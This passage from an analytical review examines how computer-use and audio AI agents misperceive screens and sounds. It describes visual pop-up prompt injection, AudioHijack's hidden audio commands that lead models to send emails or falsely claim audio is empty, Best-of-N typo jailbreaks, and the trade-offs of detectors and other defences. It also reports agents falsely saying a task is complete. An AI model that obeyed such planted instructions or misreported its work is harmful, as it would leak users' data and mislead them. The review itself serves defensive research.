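Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The compromise rate fell to 0% for both agents, but the false alarm rate on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent.

Suppose an agent sees 1,000 pop-ups, one of them malicious, and the retrained detector catches it. The detector would also raise false alarms on the other 999, about 389 for the computer-use agent (999 × 0.389) and 766 for the browser-use agent (999 × 0.767). In these tests an alarm ends the run, so the agent would abandon hundreds of legitimate tasks to avoid one attack. The original detector would raise only about 11 false alarms but would almost always miss the malicious pop-up.

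The harmless pop-ups were close copies of the attacks, and a detector would probably do better on a typical cookie banner. But the retrained detector also flagged many harmless pop-ups that were not copies. On those from the older test set, its false alarm rate was 45.6% for the computer-use agent and 42.1% for the browser-use agent. The 0% compromise rate is also a best case, because Zhang and colleagues describe no separate set of attack pages for testing and did not test the new detector against an attacker who knew about it.

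A detector that relies only on the screenshot can't fully avoid a trade-off between missing fake prompts and blocking real ones. If a real sign-in prompt and a fake one look the same, the detector has to classify them the same way, and lowering its threshold to catch more fakes also blocks more real prompts. To tell them apart, it needs other evidence, such as the address the button links to.

### Why Anthropic's figures are so much lower

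Commercial developers report far better results. In the system card (the safety report issued with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic reports that computer-use attacks succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%). Claude Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5's computer-use attack success rate was 0.18% with extended reasoning and 3.57% without it. Anthropic has since announced Fable 5.1's successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

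Better models surely account for part of the gap between 0.07% and 92%. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 during computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. The closest comparable figure for Fable 5.1 is 14%, since at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 2 of the 14 scenarios.

That 14% is also a fairer comparison with AdaptiveVPI than 0.07%. The lower figure is Anthropic's average over every attempt, whereas in the adaptive version of AdaptiveVPI, Zhang and colleagues selected one page from each search and measured how often that page worked. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because even their fixed pages succeeded about nine times in ten. But they tested no large commercial model. Besides Qwen, they tested only two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, on pages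 that had already worked against Qwen. Average compromise rates in those tests ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%.

An attack's success rate depends on the strength of the attacker as well as the model. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that had been trained on the same scenarios. In coding tests, Shade's success rate against Opus 5 was 2.68%. Gray Swan then built a stronger version for coding environments, and the rate rose to 90.93%, or 18.21% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Anthropic reports no such upgrade for computer use, so the 0.07% success rate there might not hold against a stronger attacker.

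The browser results have a similar weakness. In 110 test environments with ten attempts in each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with them. The safeguards combine detectors for planted instructions with a second check on each proposed action. But red-teamers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so this result doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who had studied them. Anthropic's browser table also gives no false alarm rate.

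Other developers had published less by spring 2026. According to a VentureBeat comparison, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had one prompt injection score, which covered known attacks through connectors (links to outside services), and Google had published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

### Hidden commands in ordinary audio

A user who is watching the screen can see a pop-up. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack meant to hide the instruction from the user. It alters a recording so that an audio-language model, which takes in sound and text together, produces a response the attacker chose. The user might ask for a summary of a meeting, and the model might instead search the web or send an email. Unlike the pop-up, this attack corrupts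 the model's perception, because nobody in the recording speaks the command.

The attacker controls the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask. Chen and colleagues therefore prepared each clip against 100 sample requests, much as Han and colleagues prepared their WebMirage photos against many page layouts. They then tested each clip on 100 new requests. They also pushed the model to give the clip more attention relative to the user's request. On one model, clips prepared against a single request and without the added attention succeeded far less often on new requests.

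AudioHijack's average success rate on new requests across 13 open models was between 79% and 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The milder kinds included refusing a request or claiming that the audio was empty. On three models that can use tools, the attack also triggered web searches, file downloads and emails containing the user's calendar. SpeechGPT was the main exception, with success rates of only 15% to 42% on misbehaviour that didn't involve tools. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of sound tokens, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to adjust the audio.

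Longer recordings weaken the attack but don't stop it. When 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording were altered, in 58% of trials Gemma-3n, the smallest model, falsely reported that it could not hear the audio. With 30 seconds altered, the rate was 89%.

Chen and colleagues' tests of "commercial voice agents" covered only three hosted models, from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI, using tools the researchers had defined themselves. They chose clips that had already worked on open versions of the same or closely related models. Attacks aimed at tool misuse succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini and 41% on the larger Voxtral Small. Chen and colleagues concede that attacks still transfer poorly between model families, so these results are weak evidence about ChatGPT's voice mode or Gemini Live.

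### Would a listener notice?

Chen and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they relied on acoustic measures and ran no listener test. The signal-to-noise ratio for speech was 29.3 decibels, which means the change had about 1/850 of the recording's power. Estimated speech quality was 3.16 on a scale that tops out at about 4.5. Listeners usually describe a score of 3 as "fair", so some might well notice a difference.

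The comparison also understates how much the attack changes the recording. AudioHijack disguises its changes as the echo of a room, and Chen and colleagues measured distortion against a copy that already had an echo, so their figures leave out the echo itself. That echo may not arouse suspicion in a meeting recording, but it is more likely to in a studio podcast.

### Why microphone defences don't carry over

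DolphinAttack, an ultrasound attack from 2017, worked because a microphone's electronics distort the signal into an ordinary voice command, which assistants such as Siri and Alexa recognised correctly. A defender can filter out the ultrasound before that happens, or detect it by comparing how it reaches several microphones, as EarArray does.

Neither defence would stop AudioHijack. Its changes are in the audible frequencies that models also use, so filtering out all of those frequencies would remove the speech too. An uploaded recording also bypasses the victim's microphone. However, Chen and colleagues did not test phones or smart speakers, so AudioHijack's success with digital files doesn't show that a clip would still work when a loudspeaker plays it across a room.

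Defences inside the software have a mixed record. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) made small changes to spoken questions to get speech models to give harmful answers. These attacks succeeded about 90% of the time with full access to the model and 10% when transferred from another model. Adding random noise to the audio reduced their success considerably. However, the attacker in that study was the person asking the question, whereas AudioHijack's changes are designed to work alongside requests the attacker has never heard. Chen and colleagues did not test the noise defence against AudioHijack.

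They did test WaveGuard, which distorts a recording and checks whether the model's output changes. It did little better than guessing, perhaps because the distortions left the echo-like changes intact. Hiding parts of the audio from the model worked better, but when the detector was set to miss attacks and flag harmless clips at the same rate, that rate was still 21% to 36%. Asking the model to review its own answer caught only 28% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 4%. Adding warnings and examples to the prompt barely helped against most kinds of misbehaviour.

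The most successful detector checked whether the model was giving unusually high attention to the audio and too little to the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attacker knew about the detector and reduced the attack's effect on attention, it caught 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. If half the clips in these tests were hostile, the false alarm rate would have been about 2% with the original attacks and 8% with the adapted ones. Companies that only rent access to a model usually can't inspect its attention, so this defence is mostly useful to the model's developers.

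### Small changes to text

Text attacks can be even simpler, since a model reads words as tokens. Swapping two letters in "refund" can break one familiar token into several rare fragments, while a synonym replaces it with a different valid token. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2020), Jin, Jin and colleagues drove most of the older classifiers they targeted below 10% accuracy by replacing fewer than a fifth of the words. Larger models usually recover the meaning. Cao and colleagues found in *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) that GPT-4 could reconstruct sentences almost perfectly even when every word's letters were scrambled. Attackers can still succeed by trying repeatedly. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random variations of spelling and capitals per harmful request and got past GPT-4o's safety training 89% of the time. These models are too old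 to show how often a 2026 agent would fail, but the results suggest that a single typo is a minor danger compared with unlimited retries.

### Limits outside perception

According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Operators therefore have to assume that some planted instructions will get through, and to limit what the agent can do when that happens.

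Restricting an agent's permissions is the most direct way to limit the damage. An agent that only has to summarise the news or find the cheapest television doesn't need to download files, use passwords or grant permissions. If its software blocked all three, every compromise measured in AdaptiveVPI would fail on those tasks, however the model interpreted the pop-up. Booking a hotel is harder to protect because it may require an account. A password manager that fills in a password only at the correct web address would still keep it from the attacker's page, since the pop-up's wording can't change the address the browser records. These restrictions will sometimes block the agent from a legitimate step that nobody anticipated.

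User confirmation can stop an action that the permissions allow. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Voxtral Mini often requested confirmation before emailing the user's calendar, and that attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 95% on Ultravox. Requiring confirmation through ordinary software would be safer because it wouldn't depend on the model under attack. The user also needs to see where the email or password is going. A deceived agent's summary, such as that the site needs a sign-in to continue, would mislead the user too. Users who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests will probably stop reading them.

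A third approach separates the user's instructions from everything the agent reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted content but cannot use tools, and software tracks where each piece of data came from before allowing an action. The system completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended one. It should block AudioHijack's tool calls when the user types the request and the recording arrives separately. In a live voice chat, however, the request and the attacker's sound may reach the model in the same stream.

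This design is hard to apply to web pages because an agent often can't plan its next click before it sees the page. A fake sign-in prompt can also match a sound plan that includes signing in, so the address check is still needed. A WebMirage photo contains no instruction to separate out, so an agent following the user's plan exactly could still buy the wrong rug.

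## Perception errors without an attacker

An agent can also click the wrong rug on a page that nobody has tampered with. In their survey, Liu, Li and colleagues attribute such errors to several causes. Models perform worse on inputs unlike their training data and in new settings. Sensor noise, hidden objects and changing light make inputs harder to interpret. Some models process only a small part of an image at once or reason poorly about it, and overconfidence can lead a system to rely on a wrong interpretation.

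The survey gives no figures for how much each cause matters, which surely depends on the agent. Lighting and noise affect a robot's camera but not a screenshot, which is an exact copy of the screen. For an agent that uses software, the more likely causes of error are training data, image resolution, and pop-ups or windows that cover the target.

### Clicking the wrong place

An agent can interpret its task correctly and still click the wrong place. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng et al., 2025) measured how often this happens. Each model received a screenshot and a short instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and its answer counted as correct if the point it chose fell inside a box that an expert had drawn around the target. The 1,581 screenshots came from professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, from office software and from three operating systems.

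The targets cover only 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, an earlier benchmark. On a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, a square of that area is about 76 pixels wide. UGround, one of the models tested, supports images up to 1,344 pixels wide, and shrinking the screenshot to that width would leave the square about 27 pixels wide.

The best model in early 2025, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%, and GPT-4o scored 0.8%. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the targets with text labels but only 4.0% of the icons. Li and colleagues attribute this gap partly to training data, since the icons in professional software rarely appear in the web pages that most models learn from. Their test with Chinese instructions is clearer evidence that training matters. UGround's score fell by more than half, to 7.7%, when the instructions were in Chinese, and the screenshots were the same, so resolution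 cannot explain the drop.

Newer models have surpassed those scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, lists 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all without tools. Astra still misses about one target in 14, though the targets are deliberately hard. Its partial-credit score on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whole computer tasks, is 72.6%. Agents can also fail those tasks through bad planning, so the gap between the two scores does not measure misperception.

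A high score also doesn't show how serious the remaining misses are. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (2025) points out that most benchmarks record only the target's bounding box, not the elements around it. They therefore score a miss that lands on empty space the same as one that lands on "Delete".

### Drawn off the task

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, tested whether harmless content could distract an agent. They built 1,198 screenshots containing pop-up offers, invented search results, unrelated products or chat messages about something else. On average across the four settings, GPT-4o chose the right action 74.3% of the time and followed the distraction 9.1% of the time. GLM-4v, a weaker model, followed it 28.4% of the time.

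Not all of these were perception errors, since an agent can read a coupon offer correctly and still wrongly accept it. Each case was also a single screenshot with a single action, so the test could not measure whether an agent would notice its mistake and return to the task. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested newer models on whole tasks. They added 42 kinds of everyday disturbance to 207 web and mobile tasks and ran seven agents, six on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. Completion rates fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% relative to undisturbed runs. An agent that normally completed 80% of its tasks would therefore complete between 17% and 69% of them.

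Even these rates overstate the agents' reliability, because a task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 87.5%. The disturbances also included pages that loaded late and controls that behaved unexpectedly, so only part of the drop in performance comes from what the agent saw.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined individual failures in *AgentHijack*, a benchmark unrelated to the attack of the same name. They added nine ordinary disruptions to desktop tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, clicked on pop-ups even when the button it needed was in full view. When a window closed unexpectedly, it attributed this to its own last action. When the network was down, it kept trying actions that could not work. Only the clicks on pop-ups look like a problem with finding things on the screen. In the other two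 cases, the model misjudged why the screen looked as it did.

### Reporting what is not there

Some agents act on things that do not exist. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a user asks an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form. The form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent reports a Submit button and tries to click it. The agent's error is a false belief about the page. If it had known which buttons were there and chosen "Cancel", it would have made a planning error instead.

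In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted agents' mistakes into eight types to see how common perception errors are. Four types concern perception: misreading the state of the whole screen, inventing an element, getting an element's properties wrong, and confusing how elements relate. The other four concern reasoning, such as ignoring an instruction. They did not blame an agent for missing information that a person with the same screenshot and history would also lack.

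Three small open models hallucinated in 41.3% to 57.5% of their answers to queries chosen because they tend to cause errors, so everyday rates should be lower. These figures include reasoning errors as well as perception errors. They also vary with the AI judge used, and one model's rate was 54.5% with Gemini 3 as the judge but 39.0% with another. In a separate test, Gemini 3 matched the experts' labels 81.4% of the time.

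Sometimes the surrounding software gives the model wrong information about the screen. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it covers to screen evidence that was nonexistent, out of date or tied to the wrong target. The desktop agent Clevrr-Computer always reported the screen size to its model as 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. On a screen 2,560 pixels wide, a button 2,000 pixels from the left edge would appear to be at 1,500. Unless other software corrected the coordinates, the agent would click 500 pixels too far left, no matter how accurate its model's vision was.

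In the same study, the smartphone agent AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 detected elements. The software crashed, which made the error obvious. A false report that a task is complete is more dangerous because the agent stops working and the user has no reason to check the result.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent perceives each step of a 30-step task correctly 98% of the time. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. At 95% per step, it is about 21%.

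Checking changes this a great deal. Let *p* be the chance of perceiving a step correctly, *c* the share of errors that a check catches in time for one fresh attempt, and *f* the share of correct steps that the check spoils by persuading the agent to change its mind. The chance that a step ends well is

$$s = p(1-f) + (1-p)\,c\,p,$$

and the chance of finishing the task is *s*³⁰. The table assumes that the check catches 80% of errors.

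| Correct perception per step | No check | Check that spoils nothing | Check that spoils 2% of correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | 88% | 48% |
| 95% | 21% | 70% | 39% |

The check in the last column helps the weaker agent and harms the stronger one. The stronger agent is right 98% of the time, so the check has few errors to fix and many correct steps it could spoil. The check breaks even when *f* equals *c*(1 − *p*), so the more accurate the agent, the lower *f* must be for the check to help. The break-even value is 4% for the weaker agent and 1.6% for the stronger one.

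Real errors are not independent. If an agent's mistakes cluster in a few difficult programs, most of its other tasks will go better than expected from the table. But a model that misreads an unfamiliar icon will probably misread it again, so retrying will help less than if errors were independent. Some steps also can't simply be retried. For example, if an agent notices only after paying that it chose the wrong rug, it needs a refund.

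### More data, closer views and page structure

Liu, Li and colleagues recommend more diverse training data, which is sensible, but adding examples alone can make a model worse in some respects. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,000 examples of good agent behaviour. Its hallucination rate fell from 57.5% to 39.2%, but its ScreenSpot-Pro score also fell, from 22.6% to 17.3%. After they added structured reasoning and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards for good ones, the score rose to 31.3% and the hallucination rate fell to 25.0%.

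The amount of training data matters less than expected. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro after training on 18,500 examples, beating similar models trained on millions of examples. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model was built on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had already learned to use screens. The new model also learned to narrow its view of the screen in stages.

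Zooming in has the clearest evidence, at least for small models. Li and colleagues had OS-Atlas-7B guess the target's location, cropped the screenshot to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels around that point and asked again. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 40.2% without additional training. A crop of 512 by 512 pixels gave only 25.1%, probably because it cut away too much context. The method also fails when the first guess is so far off that the crop misses the target. Having GPT-4o suggest where to look raised accuracy to 48.1%, even though GPT-4o could hardly locate anything itself.

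Each zoom takes another model call, and searching several areas takes more. Zooming can improve results much less for the strongest models, since GPT-6 Astra already scores 92.7% without tools. Icons were still difficult with GPT-4o's help, with a score of 22.4%, so a closer view does not replace knowing what a symbol means.

Giving an agent the page's structure can spare it from working out coordinates, but can also make distractions easier to act on. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o a text list of the available actions beside each pop-up screenshot, its share of invalid actions fell from 6.8% to 0.9%. But it followed the pop-up more often, in 26.0% of cases rather than 6.5%, and its correct choices fell from 86.6% to 73.0%.

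The result was different in chat windows, where GPT-4o had trouble finding any valid action. The list raised its correct choices from 24.6% to 67.3%, but distractions also rose, from 19.1% to 30.0%. Page structure therefore seems most useful when the agent cannot find the controls. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may cope better with the extra text.

### Checking the screen and knowing when to doubt

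The checks that take the least compute use ordinary software rather than a model. Software can confirm that element 70 exists before AppAgent taps it, or measure the display before telling the model its size. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* recommends checking evidence against the live screen in this way. Checking that an element exists would catch the imaginary Submit button, but not a click on the wrong rug, because that rug exists.

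After an action, an agent can check a new screenshot to see whether the basket contains the right product. The evidence that such checks help is encouraging, but the studies tested them alongside other changes. Sun, Zhu and colleagues report gains across their disruptions after adding an "onlooker" that summarises what the agent has done and checks the environment for faults, but they also trained the agent to find targets better. Jin and colleagues had their models describe the screen, reason, act and then reflect. This cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate to 29.3%, from 39.2% with training on examples alone, though the description may have contributed as much as the reflection.

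Uncertainty estimates could limit checking to the steps that need it. A model could proceed when it assigns most of its probability to one button, and zoom in or ask the user when it splits its probability evenly between two. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* estimates a model's confidence from how sharply its probabilities peak around a location.

Using uncertainty estimates to decide when an agent should ask for help works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. An agent that is wrongly sure it sees a Submit button will not ask. ScreenSpot-Pro scores don't show whether current models meet this condition, because the benchmark gives no credit for either a wrong click or an admission of doubt. For now, uncertainty estimates are a reasonable way to choose which steps to check, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip checking a payment.

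### Does self-correction still make answers worse?

Liu, Li and colleagues warn that advanced language models may make their answers worse when they try to correct them. The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), in which Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Like the stronger agent in the table, GPT-4 started with few wrong answers to fix and many right answers that a review could spoil.

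That experiment tested a 2023 model on text and gave it nothing new to look at. An agent can get new evidence by taking a fresh screenshot, but if it only rereads its own description of the old one, it will probably repeat any mistake in that description. The reviewer that Wu, Shah and colleagues tested had the same problem when it received the attacker's captions.

The warning is probably too strong for the best 2026 models, but the evidence is limited. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 checks its own work better than earlier models. Anthropic also advises developers to drop verification instructions written for those models, because they make Opus 5 check too much. This suggests the more immediate problem is now wasted time, but it doesn't establish how often Opus 5 abandons a correct reading of a screenshot, the figure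 a developer would need to compare with the 1.6% break-even point.

### Adaptive Resonance Theory

The survey's most unusual suggestion is Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART), a family of brain-inspired learning methods that Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter developed. An ART network compares each new input with the categories it has stored. If the best match is close enough, the network adjusts that category; otherwise it creates a new one. A threshold called vigilance sets how close the match must be. For example, if an input has ten active features and a stored category shares eight of them, the match is 0.8. The input joins that category if vigilance is 0.7 but starts a new one if vigilance is 0.9.

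ART is attractive because it lets a network learn something new without overwriting what it already knows. Jin and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when extra training lowered their model's ScreenSpot-Pro score. Liu, Li and colleagues call ART especially promising and conclude that it reduces perceptual errors, but they cite only one source and give no measurements from an agent.

None of the agents in the studies above uses ART, and it probably would not fix most of their mistakes. An ART network usually sorts features that another system has already extracted. If a vision model shrinks a screenshot until two icons look identical, the ART network will receive the same features for both and put them in the same category.
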